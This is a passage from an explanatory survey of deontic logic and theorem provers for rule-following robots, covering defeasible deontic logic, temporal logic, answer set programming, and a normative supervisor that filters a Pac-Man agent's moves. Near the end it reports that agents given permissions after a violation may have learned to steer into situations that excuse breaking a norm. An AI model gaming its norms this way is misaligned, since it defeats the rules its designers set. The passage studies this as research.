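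The rule ¬s ⇒ O(¬t) also applies to a surgeon who never had a duty to operate, which is harmless here but would not be in every case. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, imagines a privacy act under which anyone who collects personal information illegally can make up for it by destroying the information unread. If the rule's only condition were collecting the information, people who had collected it lawfully would have to destroy it too. In DDL, designers can prevent this by making both O(¬collect) and "collect" conditions of the rule, so that it applies only after a violation.

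Neufeld reports a harder problem that arises when the agent can take only one action at a time. Suppose the household robot, with its two duties about the antique vase, can leave the vase alone, move it gently or move it roughly. The situation description doesn't include the robot's next action, so the rule about moving the vase gently never applies. The designers can solve this by adding the action under consideration to the facts. But strict rules make the three actions mutually exclusive, so the duty to leave the vase alone forbids moving it either gently or roughly, and the strict rules defeat the defeasible rule about moving it gently. The prover then returns the same result for a gentle move and a rough one, and someone has to compare the two violations outside the logic.

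### Obligations with a backup

DDL has a special operator for duties that make up for a violation. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that, if the agent violates this obligation, b becomes obligatory. The chain can continue, as in this rule from Governatori and colleagues:

invoice ⇒ O(pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest).

To derive the duty to pay 5% interest, the prover must show that the customer had a duty to pay within seven days and violated it. If the same information were split into three rules, a customer who paid late with 10% interest would have broken two of them. Under the single rule, that customer has complied with the contract, though less well than one who paid on time.

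The paper's definition counts an obligation as violated unless the facts include its fulfilment. On the day the invoice arrives, the customer hasn't paid yet, so the prover would also derive the duties to pay 5% and 10% interest. The designers must therefore run the check only after each deadline, or use a logic that represents time. *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) extends a logic of violations to represent time.

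Compensation is stronger than a contrary-to-duty obligation. If we wrote Jones's duties as ⇒ O(s ⊗ ¬t), keeping quiet would make up for not operating, which is absurd. Governatori and colleagues also use ⊗ for penalties. They represent an Australian ban on unlicensed credit activity as a chain that ends in a fine of 2,000 penalty units. Treating a fine as compensation seems a poor fit for a robot. A fine is meant to deter, unlike interest on a late payment, which is part of a bargain. If the designers encode fines with ⊗, a robot whose owner is willing to pay can break the ban and still count as compliant.

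### The dispute over temporal logic

Many engineers would prefer linear temporal logic (LTL), which already has good software and in which G(p) means that p is always true. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, argue that it suits legal norms poorly, on the basis of an example inspired by real norms. Governatori's privacy act shows what can go wrong. It has three sections:

- collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order;
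- destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence;
- collecting medical information is forbidden unless one is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information and later destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for collecting the personal information, but the company was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

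Governatori translates prohibitions with G and permissions with ◇, where ◇(p) means that p is true now or at some later moment. ◇(p) is equivalent to ¬G(¬p), just as P(p) is to ¬O(¬p) in SDL. The prohibition in the third section becomes

G(¬personal) → G(¬medical).

The company did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever the company does with medical records. Its conduct also satisfies the other formulas, so under this translation the company has complied with the act.

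In a reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. "You may collect it" plainly doesn't mean "you will collect it at some point". They show that ordinary LTL can sort every possible course of events correctly. For instance, there is a violation exactly when

◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy))).

The company had no order when it collected the medical information, so this formula is true and the company has broken the law.

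The reply is correct about what LTL can express, and Governatori had already conceded that the example refutes only one translation. But he also objected that such a formula is useless if people must first work out which courses of events are illegal. The formula illustrates this, because it contains no permission. Alechina and colleagues had to work out for themselves that medical information may be collected exactly when there is a court order. In DDL the prover can do that:

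- ⇒ O(¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- order ⇒ P(personal)
- ⇒ O(¬medical)
- P(personal) ⇒ P(medical)

Here the arrow ⇒ leads to a permission. Such a rule blocks a prohibition as a defeater does, but its conclusion can also serve as a condition in other rules. Both permissions outrank the prohibitions they oppose. Without a court order, P(personal) can't be proved, so the rule for P(medical) doesn't apply and O(¬medical) follows. If the legislator later allows people to collect personal information with consent, the designers add one rule, and the permission to collect medical information follows from it. In the LTL formula, they would have to find and change every condition that the new permission affects. This is easy for an act with three sections, but probably not for a whole traffic code. Neufeld's dissertation offers a partial remedy, a method for automatically producing LTL formulas from certain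 systems of norms.

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause LTL a different difficulty. Suppose a travelling merchant must keep out of dangerous areas, but must give up its goods if bandits attack it in one. If one joins the two duties in a single formula,

G(¬danger) ∧ G(danger ∧ attack → unload),

the part about unloading adds nothing, because a merchant that is never in danger satisfies it automatically. An agent that has already entered a dangerous area gets no guidance.

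In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write a separate formula for the violation of each norm, using a version of LTL for finite sequences of events. The agent learns by trial and error in a simulated game and loses points whenever one of these formulas becomes true. It loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload during an attack. After training, the merchant unloaded its goods in a dangerous area it could not avoid, then stayed out of a second one.

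The merchant agent's training handles exceptions by refunding the penalty. The agent loses 100 points for collecting wood, but gets them back if it has no wood yet. It learned to collect wood exactly once. The refund has to equal the penalty, since a smaller refund would leave part of the penalty on a permitted action, and a larger one would reward the agent for using its permission.

These results don't refute Governatori and Hashmi. The 2024 paper accepts that no formula of this logic faithfully expresses obligation. It shows that an agent can learn to act as the norms require in a few small cases, using penalties the researchers set by trial and error. DDL is the better choice for a robot that must prove an action is permitted before taking it. Temporal logic is better for deadlines. The paper points out that earlier work with the DDL prover neglects norms about time, while temporal logic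 can easily express a duty to reach the market before sunset, and the merchant learned to obey such a duty.

### Answer set programming with weak constraints

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use answer set programming (ASP) instead of a special logic for norms. An ASP solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent sets of statements that satisfy all the rules of a program. A weak constraint is a condition that an answer set may violate for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver keeps the answer sets with the lowest total penalty, comparing penalties at the highest level first.

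All their programs share a core. For each action, the solver tries both possibilities for whether the action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The core excludes answer sets in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to do something obligatory. The designers then add a weak constraint for each norm. For example, they can impose a penalty at level 2 if meeting a friend for dinner is not obligatory, and one at level 3 if helping one's child in an emergency is not obligatory. When the agent can't do both, a single answer set remains, in which it ought to help the child.

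If both duties had the same weight and level, two answer sets would remain, one for each duty. Doing neither would incur a higher penalty, so the solver would reject it. For the two alarms, this is clearly better than the DDL rules under which the robot may stay where it is.

Violations are harder to represent. In the common core the agent does everything obligatory, so once Jones has failed to operate, no answer set can contain his duty to operate. The program can still derive that he ought to keep quiet, but it records the broken duty only as a cost. The DDL prover returns O(s) alongside the fact ¬s, so its output shows which duty Jones violated.

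This difference also affects how the designers write exceptions. In a standard test case, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. A fence by the sea violates nothing, so it can be any colour. In DDL one can write

- ⇒ O(¬fence)
- O(¬fence), fence ⇒ O(white)
- sea ⇝ P(fence)

By the sea, the prover can't derive O(¬fence), so the rule about white fences doesn't apply. Hatschka and colleagues can't use the violated prohibition as a condition, because the core excludes any answer set that contains both the prohibition and the fence. They have to write the exception for the sea into the rule about white fences as well as into the prohibition. If a legislator later added an exception for cottages with dogs, a programmer would need to remember to add it to both.

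Hatschka and colleagues note that complicated systems of norms can lead to large programs, and that their method makes all obligations comparable, even where no sensible ranking exists. They also find it awkward to encode duties to maintain a state. For example, a robot that must ensure a child stays dry may have to keep her indoors when it is about to rain, so forbidding it to splash her is not enough.

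## How a theorem prover finds an answer, and when it fails to

A logic determines which verdicts follow from the rules and facts, but a program still has to find them before the robot moves. To show that driving straight on at a red light is forbidden, many provers add the assumption that it is not forbidden to their premises and look for a contradiction. In SDL, the search for this example is short enough to write out in full.

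### A proof that the car may not drive straight on

The premises are:

- red
- red → O(¬proceed)
- O(straight → proceed)

The last premise means that driving straight on counts as proceeding. It has an O in front because the proof is about ideal worlds, and the definition has to be true there too. The goal is O(¬straight).

The prover begins by replacing O(p) with the statement that p is true in every ideal world. Let a be the actual world, let R(a, v) mean that v is an ideal world as judged from a, and read ∀v as "for every v". The premises become:

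1. red(a)
2. red(a) → ∀v (R(a, v) → ¬proceed(v))
3. ∀v (R(a, v) → (straight(v) → proceed(v)))

The goal becomes ∀v (R(a, v) → ¬straight(v)). If it were false, the car would drive straight on in at least one ideal world. The prover gives that world a new name, b, and continues:

4. R(a, b), from the negated goal.
5. straight(b), also from the negated goal.
6. ∀v (R(a, v) → ¬proceed(v)), from lines 1 and 2.
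7. ¬proceed(b), from lines 4 and 6.
8. straight(b) → proceed(b), from lines 3 and 4.
9. proceed(b), from lines 5 and 8.

Lines 7 and 9 contradict each other, so b can't exist, and O(¬straight) follows. The prover had to choose what to substitute for v, but b was the only useful candidate. In a larger problem, it may spend most of its time on substitutions that don't contribute to a proof.

Many provers organise the search as a tableau, a tree that branches wherever a formula leaves alternatives. Line 8 creates two branches, one where the car doesn't drive straight on in b and one where it proceeds in b. The first contradicts line 5 and the second contradicts line 7. A contradiction closes a branch, and the proof is complete when every branch is closed, as both are here.

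### A missing definition and its counter-model

Now suppose the goal is O(¬right), that turning right is forbidden. The three premises don't mention turning right, because the designers forgot to write that it counts as proceeding. The prover again names an ideal world b, this time one where the car turns right. It derives ¬proceed(b) as before, and then ¬straight(b), but no contradiction. One branch stays open, and it describes a counter-model:

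| World | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| a (actual) | red | proceed, straight, right |
| b (ideal) | right | red, proceed, straight |

Axiom A3 requires b to have an ideal world too, and b can serve as its own. All the premises are true in this model, but the goal is false. The model also shows the mistake, since a car in b turns right without proceeding, which makes no sense. If the designers add O(right → proceed), the branch closes and the prover derives the prohibition.

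Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, also use open branches, but to work out what somebody should check. Their example is the rule that people under 21 ought not to drink beer. If a customer is 19, every open branch contains the obligation not to drink beer, so a waiter should check what she is drinking. If a customer is drinking beer, no obligation about age follows, because the rule "if under 21, then O(no beer)" doesn't imply "if beer, then O(not under 21)". Furbach and Schon have to add the second rule by hand. Without it, a robot waiter wouldn't check the age of customers who are drinking beer.

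### Three ways for a permission to lack a proof

The formula P(right) means that the car turns right in at least one ideal world. The prover can't prove this from the original three premises either, because there is a counter-model in which the car waits in every ideal world. So neither P(right) nor O(¬right) has a proof. Turning right is therefore weakly permitted by definition, but a robot that acts only on a proof of P(right) will stay where it is.

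The prover also can't prove that driving straight on is permitted, but here it has proved O(¬straight), which is equivalent to ¬P(straight). A counter-model to P(right) alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because P(straight) has a counter-model too. To tell them apart, the software has to run a second search, for a proof of the prohibition.

A search can also run out of time before the prover finds a proof or establishes that none exists. If the robot needs a proof of permission before acting, it does not act after a time-out. If it may do anything for which the prover finds no prohibition, it treats a time-out as a weak permission, and a slower computer would allow more actions. The software therefore has to distinguish between cases where no proof exists and cases where the prover has not found one yet.

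### What each logic costs

A problem is decidable if some program always ends with the right answer, yes or no. Propositional SDL, which has letters but no variables for objects, is decidable because the prover needs to check only finitely many models. If a problem contains k obligations, none inside another, and has a counter-model, then it has one with the actual world and at most k ideal worlds. The search for O(¬right) involved four letters and three obligations, so four worlds are enough. Each letter is true or false in each world, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. With 30 letters and 20 obligations there are 2⁶³⁰, too many for a practical prover to try them all.

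| Logic | Does the search always end? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional SDL | yes | PSPACE-complete: known methods can take exponential time |
| First-order logic | only if there is a proof | no limit |
| SLEEC rules in propositional logic | yes | coNP-complete: known methods can take exponential time |
| Propositional DDL | yes | linear in the size of the theory |

First-order logic has variables, so one formula can cover every pedestrian. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is provable. A complete prover eventually finds a proof if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever. If the robot has a finite list of the objects around it, designers can avoid this by replacing each rule with all its instances, a step called grounding. The result is propositional. But a rule with three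 variables and 50 objects has 125,000 instances. According to the documentation of spindle-rust, a recent version of the DDL prover SPINdle, grounding can be exponential in the number of conditions in a rule.

Troquard and colleagues proved the result for SLEEC rules, and it holds even if every condition and obligation is a single letter or its negation. They also found an easy class, in which every condition is a negated letter and every obligation is a plain one. They call such restrictions drastic, though for a single rule the restriction can be mild. The curtains rule fits if the designers replace "the user asks" with "not silent" and "highly distressed" with "not calm". But if another rule needs "calm" as a condition, the rules no longer all fit, because that condition is a plain letter.

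Missing facts also cause much of the difficulty. If a robot knows whether each condition is true, and the obligations are simple ones like opening the curtains, it only has to look up which rules apply. If 20 conditions are unknown, they have about a million possible combinations of true and false, and an obligation follows only if it holds in all of them.

DDL avoids this difficulty because it doesn't reason by cases, but it can miss obligations as a result. Suppose a highly distressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and the robot can't tell whether she is dressed. The curtains rule requires the robot to open them if she is dressed and also if she isn't, so a classical prover derives that it must open them. In DDL, the same rule is written in two versions, one requiring the fact "dressed" and the other "not dressed". The robot has neither fact, so the prover derives no obligation.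 Designers can fix this example by adding a rule for distressed users that doesn't mention clothes, but they have to notice the problem first.

### Hyper and the hospital robots

One way to automate a deontic logic is to translate it into a form that an existing prover accepts. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, do this for SDL with the prover Hyper. They first translate SDL into description logic, a family of logics for classes of things and the relations between them. Worlds become the things, and "is an ideal world for" becomes a relation r. O(p) becomes ∀r.p, the class of things whose r-neighbours are all in p, and P(p) becomes ∃r.p, the class of things with at least one r-neighbour in p. The axiom A3 becomes the statement that everything has an r-neighbour. A second translation produces implications that Hyper can process as a tableau.

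Furbach and colleagues reran the example of the two robots in intensive care. To test whether the strictest code, O*, ensures the best outcome, they added O* to the rules together with the statement that some ideal world lacks that outcome. Hyper found a contradiction for O* but not for the other three codes, so only O* passes the test. Like the definition of driving straight on, the formulas that rank the outcomes had to be true in the ideal worlds, so Furbach and colleagues added copies of them with O in front.

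The contradiction shows that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world, meaning that it ought to occur. They overstate the result when they describe it as showing that the outcome will occur. The original version included a separate premise that the robots do what they ought to do. The rerun uses plain SDL without this premise, so a robot could still end the patient's life support in the actual world.

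Hyper can also check the rules themselves. If it finds a contradiction with no goal added, the rules and facts are inconsistent. To test whether a norm is redundant, one replaces it with its negation and runs the prover again. If the prover finds a contradiction, the norm already followed from the rest. Furbach and colleagues applied both checks to a version of Chisholm's puzzle about theft and punishment. Hyper detected the inconsistency in one translation and the redundant sentences in two others.

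They compared Hyper with Pellet, a reasoner made for description logic:

| Problem | Pellet | Hyper, proof only | Hyper, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robots | 2.548 s | 0.048 s | 2.596 s |
| Hospital robots, outcomes ranked in all worlds at once | 2.468 s | 0.048 s | 2.102 s |
| Theft and punishment | 2.31 s | 0.03 s | 1.749 s |

Furbach and colleagues consider the two programs comparable, but the middle column is more informative for a robot. A car at 50 km/h travels 36 metres in 2.596 seconds and less than a metre in 0.048 seconds. The rules rarely change while the robot is working, so engineers could translate them beforehand and add only the new facts at each step. These are very small problems, though, and we can't tell from these times how well Hyper would handle a whole traffic code.

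The approach also inherits the faults of standard deontic logic (SDL). Furbach and colleagues mention combining deontic with defeasible logic as future work. *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic*, by Casini, Meyer and colleagues, has since extended description logic to handle exceptions and conditional obligations.

### Building the logic inside Isabelle/HOL

Hyper needs a new translator for each new logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents a framework called LogiKEy that avoids this by defining the deontic operators inside higher-order logic, in the prover Isabelle/HOL. A formula such as "red" becomes a property of worlds, and O turns one such property into another. A user can then write O(p) as usual while Isabelle works with the definition. Defining one dyadic logic, Åqvist's system E, takes about 30 lines.

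Isabelle comes with Sledgehammer, which passes a problem to many outside provers, and Nitpick, which looks for finite models. Benzmüller and colleagues tried both on an example from European data protection law. Companies must process personal data lawfully and erase any data they have processed unlawfully. A contract also requires them to keep data they have processed lawfully. In the example, somebody has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

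In SDL, Nitpick found no model, and one of Isabelle's provers derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The prover also "proved" an obligation to kill a woman called Mary. In system E, the provers searched for a contradiction and timed out after 20 seconds. The time-out alone didn't show that the premises were consistent, since a longer search might have found a contradiction. But Nitpick found a model of the premises, so they are consistent. It also found a counter-model to the obligation to kill Mary.

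The published run in system E doesn't include a query about whether the company must erase Peter's data. As with other dyadic logics, the software would have to include the unlawful processing as the condition in that query, because the unconditional obligation in system E is to keep the data.

Nitpick can't always find a counter-model, even when one exists. Benzmüller and colleagues report that the model finder gave no response in a student's experiments with a logic of agency and time. Every model of that logic is infinite, and Isabelle's model finders look only for finite ones. If an obligation doesn't follow in such a logic, the prover may find no proof and the model finder no counter-model, however long they run.

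Benzmüller and colleagues say that undecidability often doesn't hinder experiments. The example supports this, but it involves only two pieces of data and two people, and they call it a first step. LogiKEy seems most useful before anyone builds the robot, when designers are still choosing a logic and want to see what each candidate implies. Once they have chosen, a prover made for that logic will probably be faster.

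### SPINdle and answer set programming

SPINdle is such a prover. Lam and Governatori, in *The making of SPINdle*, describe it as an open-source Java program that can reason with theories of over a million rules. Encoding the British Nationality Act, by comparison, took about 500 rules.

*Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (Maher, 2001) shows how to compute all the conclusions of a defeasible theory in linear time. The method first rewrites the theory in a simpler form, which makes it longer by at most a fixed factor. Then, whenever it proves a condition, it deletes that condition from every rule that contains it. When it shows that a condition has no proof, it deletes every rule that contains that condition. It handles each occurrence of a condition only once, so a theory twice as long takes about twice as long to process.

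The number of rules in a theory matters for a robot that needs several answers a second. The Pac-Man system by Neufeld and colleagues needs rules that specify when a ghost is within reach of each move. The maze has 220 cells, so a complete set would contain roughly 5,500 rules. They found it faster to generate only the rules for the current positions at each step.

SPINdle marks each formula as proved or refuted. "Refuted" means that the program has shown that no proof exists, not just that it failed to find one. Circular rules can leave a formula with neither mark. Suppose corridor A counts as closed if B is closed, and B counts as closed if A is. If nothing else closes either corridor, a person would say that both are open. But in the basic logic, refuting "A is closed" requires first refuting "B is closed", which requires refuting "A is closed". *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*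 notes that one can change the logic to deal with cycles, but this takes more computation. Neufeld and colleagues' software treats an incomplete set of conclusions from SPINdle as a failure to find a compliant action.

In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori (2024) runs the same kind of logic on an answer set solver and evaluates it on a recent set of benchmarks. The implementation is a meta-program, a program that takes other rules as data. It represents the designers' norms as facts, for example that the rule *stop* has the condition "red", and a fixed set of answer set rules specifies when a norm applies and when another defeats it. Designers can therefore change the norms without changing the rules that define the logic. Cabalar and Moar's program deolingo instead adds deontic operators to the answer set language and translates them directly.

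### Proofs as explanations and certificates

A finished proof can explain a verdict. SPINdle's log records each rule as applicable, discarded or defeated. For the car at the red light with a pedestrian 0.8 m from its turning path, the log would show that the rule against turning right applied and that the exception for right turns was discarded because the turn was not safe. A driver would give a similar explanation. Neufeld and colleagues value such explanations because a trained agent without a prover can't show why its behaviour complies with the rules.

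Isabelle's output can be even shorter. In the SDL version of the data protection example, it lists the premises each proof used. The proof that the company must erase the data uses the rule about erasing and the fact that the data was processed unlawfully. The proof that it must keep the data uses the duty to process lawfully and the contract. A reader can locate the conflict from the two lists without reading the proofs.

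In 2006, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello preferred natural deduction because people can follow every step. The red-light proof is as easy to follow in that style as it is by contradiction. In any ideal world, the car doesn't proceed. If it drove straight on it would proceed, so it doesn't drive straight on. The proof by contradiction uses the same steps, so searching for a contradiction doesn't by itself make a proof hard to read. Translating the rules for the prover does more to make it hard to read. Furbach and Schon leave out the formulas they give to Hyper because the translation introduces so many auxiliary terms.

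Designers can have both speed and readable proofs if people write the main steps and a fast prover fills in the gaps. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a formal version of the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The steps in the Isabelle file match Gewirth's, and automatic provers supply the details between them. The provers also exposed some minor flaws in the argument, which the researchers fixed. Because people must write the main steps, this method suits reviewing a rule base better than deciding what to do at a junction. A fast prover with a good log seems better for decisions on the road, and engineers can reconstruct a fuller proof later if there is an accident.

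A proof can also serve as a certificate that another program checks. The prover had to search for the nine lines about driving straight on, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. The checker can be much smaller than the prover, so engineers have less code to trust. Isabelle, for example, accepts a theorem only after a small core program has checked every inference, so a bug in an outside prover can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

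When an action is weakly permitted, a checker can examine a counter-model to the prohibition, since there is no proof to check. For SLEEC rules, the counter-model is a list of which propositional letters are true, and the checker only has to evaluate the rules against it. Proofs that an obligation follows may be much longer, and whether some proof system would always keep them reasonably short is an unsolved problem in complexity theory. In DDL, recalculating the verdicts takes little more computation than checking them, so engineers could run SPINdle and an answer set implementation on the same theory and stop the robot if their results differ. If the prover times out, there is nothing to check.

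## From proved conclusions to a chosen action

Norms usually permit a robot more than one action. A self-driving car at a red light may wait or, if the way is clear, turn right, and the Pac-Man agent often has four permitted moves out of five. The rules don't cover which action gets the car to its destination or wins the game, so a prover can't rank the options and a second component has to choose. Sometimes every action breaks some rule, and then the robot also needs a way to compare violations.

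### The normative supervisor

In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze and eats food pellets while two ghosts wander around. Colliding with a ghost normally loses the game. But after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues gave the agent a norm that forbids eating ghosts, so obeying it means giving up those points. They call this the vegan version of the game.

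The agent had already learned to play by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the points they brought. Its policy uses a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total points the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s. Without norms, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Neufeld and colleagues left this policy unchanged and put a component called a normative supervisor in front of it.

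Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in column 2, row 5. One pass through the control loop goes like this:

1. The agent's localisation module reports both positions, the ghost's state and the available moves, which are north, south, east, west and stop.
2. A translator turns the report into facts. It also writes the constitutive rules needed for these positions. Here the ghost is in range to the north, because it is one step from the cell Pac-Man would enter.
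3. SPINdle derives that moving north is forbidden, because it counts as eating the ghost. It finds no prohibition of the other moves.
4. The supervisor removes north from the list.
5. The policy picks the remaining move with the highest estimate. If north promised 600 points, east 450 and the others less, Pac-Man goes east.

Neufeld and colleagues treat moving north as a violation because it could reasonably lead to one. This holds even though the ghost might have walked away, in which case the move would have harmed nobody.

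Ronald Arkin and colleagues had described a forerunner in 2009. Their "ethical governor" was meant to constrain lethal action by an autonomous system.

Because the norms are separate from the policy, designers can change them without retraining the agent. The check is also quick. In the later vegan tests, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop to draw its conclusions from theories that rarely had more than 50 rules.

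### What happened in the maze

The maze has 97 food pellets. Each one earns 10 points, winning the game earns 500, and every step costs 1. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 for an agent that eats no ghosts. In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues tested eight sets of norms, mostly in batches of 1,000 games. These are results for a policy they call "hungry", which had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

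| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts (vegan) | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts (vegetarian) | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Vegan, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

With the supervisor enforcing the vegan norm, the agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 1,740 without it, and won almost as often. This is a good result for a filter that has no information about how to play. But a second policy, called "safe", ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games without a supervisor. It had learned to avoid all ghosts because its training didn't distinguish scared ones from dangerous ones. For a single simple norm, a suitable policy can therefore prevent most violations without the prover. The supervisor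 is more useful when the norms may change, or when the policy was trained to do what they forbid.

A batch of 100 games is also too small to show that violations never happen. In the 2021 tests, which used batches of that size, the hungry agent ate no ghosts under the vegan norm, and Neufeld and colleagues reported full compliance. These results aren't strictly comparable with those of the larger test, because the agent in the larger test had more training.

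The supervisor saves a report whenever it finds no compliant move, and Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to explain the remaining violations. In nearly all of them, Pac-Man was in a corridor between two scared ghosts, so he could end up eating one whether he moved or stood still. In one game out of two thousand, he was in a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance.

They also offer a proof that no other position leaves Pac-Man without a compliant move. It relies on two ghosts being unable to block three exits. But under their definition of "in range", a ghost diagonally ahead blocks two moves at once, so the proof holds only if the maze walls keep ghosts out of such positions. The walls probably do this where the corridors are one cell wide.

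A different problem arose in an early trial of the vegetarian version, when Pac-Man and the blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared beforehand, so no rule forbade the move. Eating the pellet made the ghost scared, and the game then counted it as eaten. The supervisor had reasoned correctly from the facts before the move, but its rules didn't cover the effects of eating a power pellet.

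Neufeld and colleagues responded by adding a norm against entering dangerous places when a ghost is near. In another 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. A better-trained agent ate none in 1,000 games even without the extra norm, perhaps because it no longer wandered into the dead end, which contains no food.

### A policy that doesn't know the rules

The last two rows of the table show what can go wrong with a filter. Pac-Man can't break the vegan norm if it never eats a power pellet, because the ghosts then never become scared. It doesn't need power pellets to win, but when Neufeld and colleagues forbade it to enter the cells containing them, it won only 13.9% of its games.

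This was partly because the forbidden cells created new dead ends, where an ordinary ghost could trap and eat Pac-Man. The supervisor ranks the norm above survival, so it would not let Pac-Man escape across a power pellet. The policy also had no information about the new norm, so it kept recommending the forbidden cell. The supervisor kept removing that move, and the second-best move was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until a ghost ate it or the ghosts' new positions changed the policy's recommendation.

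Larger forbidden areas contained food pellets that Pac-Man needed, so winning became impossible. A hospital robot could fail similarly. If its route planner doesn't know that a corridor is closed at night, the robot may wait at the door until morning, because the planner ranks every other move below the one the supervisor keeps removing.

Neufeld and colleagues also tried permissions that take effect after a violation. In one version, Pac-Man could eat any ghost once it had been forced to eat one. In 1,000 games, it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. In another version, it could then eat only ghosts of the same colour. It broke the norm 57 times and ate 68 ghosts.

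They think these agents broke the norm more often than the plain vegan agent, 55 times against 43, because the extra points taught them to enter situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That would be a serious problem, because the agents would be learning to get into situations that excuse a violation, but the difference could easily be chance. Either way, the suggested remedy of withholding the reward for anything gained through a violation seems right.

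### Punishing violations during training

The prover can also help while the agent is still learning. In the method that Neufeld calls norm-guided reinforcement learning, the software uses SPINdle to check whether each action the agent takes is provably prohibited. If it is, the agent receives a punishment. The agent learns two estimates for every action, one for points in the game and one for compliance, and uses both to choose what to do.

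Neufeld tested two ways of combining the estimates in a simplified Pac-Man game. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", and constitutive norms defined what that meant. The agent learned the same behaviour as vegan Pac-Man. Both methods led to the same policy, and the size of the punishment made no difference. The size should not matter for the method that ranks compliance above points, because punishments of 1 and 1,000 put the actions in the same order.

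Training can give the agent foresight that the supervisor lacks. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it may let Pac-Man walk into a corridor where two scared ghosts will trap it three moves later. An agent that has lost points in such corridors can learn to avoid them. But it has no proof that any move is permitted, and it may break a norm even when it has a compliant alternative. When the norms change, somebody has to train it again.

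Later work still punished violations but no longer used a theorem prover. The merchant agent of 2024 lost points whenever a temporal-logic formula for a violation became true. Two years later, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extended this method in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* to agents that use neural networks and can handle far more situations. Simple automata built from the formulas detect the violations.

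They used a smaller maze with 55 food pellets. Agents trained without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, while those punished for eating ghosts during training ate fewer than 0.01 and still won about nine games in ten. Neufeld and colleagues compare this with the supervisor's 0.02 to 0.04 ghosts per game in the larger maze, where they say ghosts are easier to avoid. The comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the idea that foresight prevents some violations that a filter can't.

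In a harder test, a second norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. Neufeld and colleagues gave this norm priority over the vegan norm, with which it conflicts. The ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost per game. With the learning algorithm PPO, the agent ate 1.03 ghosts per game and failed to eat one in time in only 3.6% of games. With another algorithm, DQN, it failed to do so in 40.6% of games and won just 18%. The norms were the same, so compliance can depend heavily on the learning algorithm.

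Somebody also has to set the punishments. Giving one norm absolute priority can make an agent useless. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car will never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues therefore use a measure that lets a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a tiny loss on a major one, and search for punishments that score well. The search tried 100 combinations and trained five agents for each. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about 5 hours on one processor core, so training all 500 for that long would take roughly 2,500 hours of processor time. With the supervisor, by contrast, adding a norm means adding a few rules.

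The two methods seem to work best together, as Neufeld and colleagues suggested in 2022. Training can teach the agent to avoid traps, and the supervisor can still block a forbidden move that training failed to discourage.

### When every action breaks a rule

A trapped Pac-Man still has to do something, even if only to stand still. For such cases the supervisor gives each available action a score. It adds the assumption that the action is obligatory to the facts, runs SPINdle again, and reads from the prover's log which rules applied and which lost out to the assumption. Rules whose conditions aren't met don't count. The score is

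score(a) = applied norms − defeated norms.

The supervisor passes along the highest-scoring action, and if several tie, the policy chooses among them. Scoring took 45.6 milliseconds on average. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas. Under his principle, the preferred option is the one that conflicts with the fewest norms.

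The score can handle some contrary-to-duty obligations. In one recorded position, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was around the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go east, go west or stop, and each move could count as eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues then added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. Going east or west now broke two norms and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. The same count would distinguish moving the antique vase gently from moving it roughly, which the prover's verdicts alone can't do.

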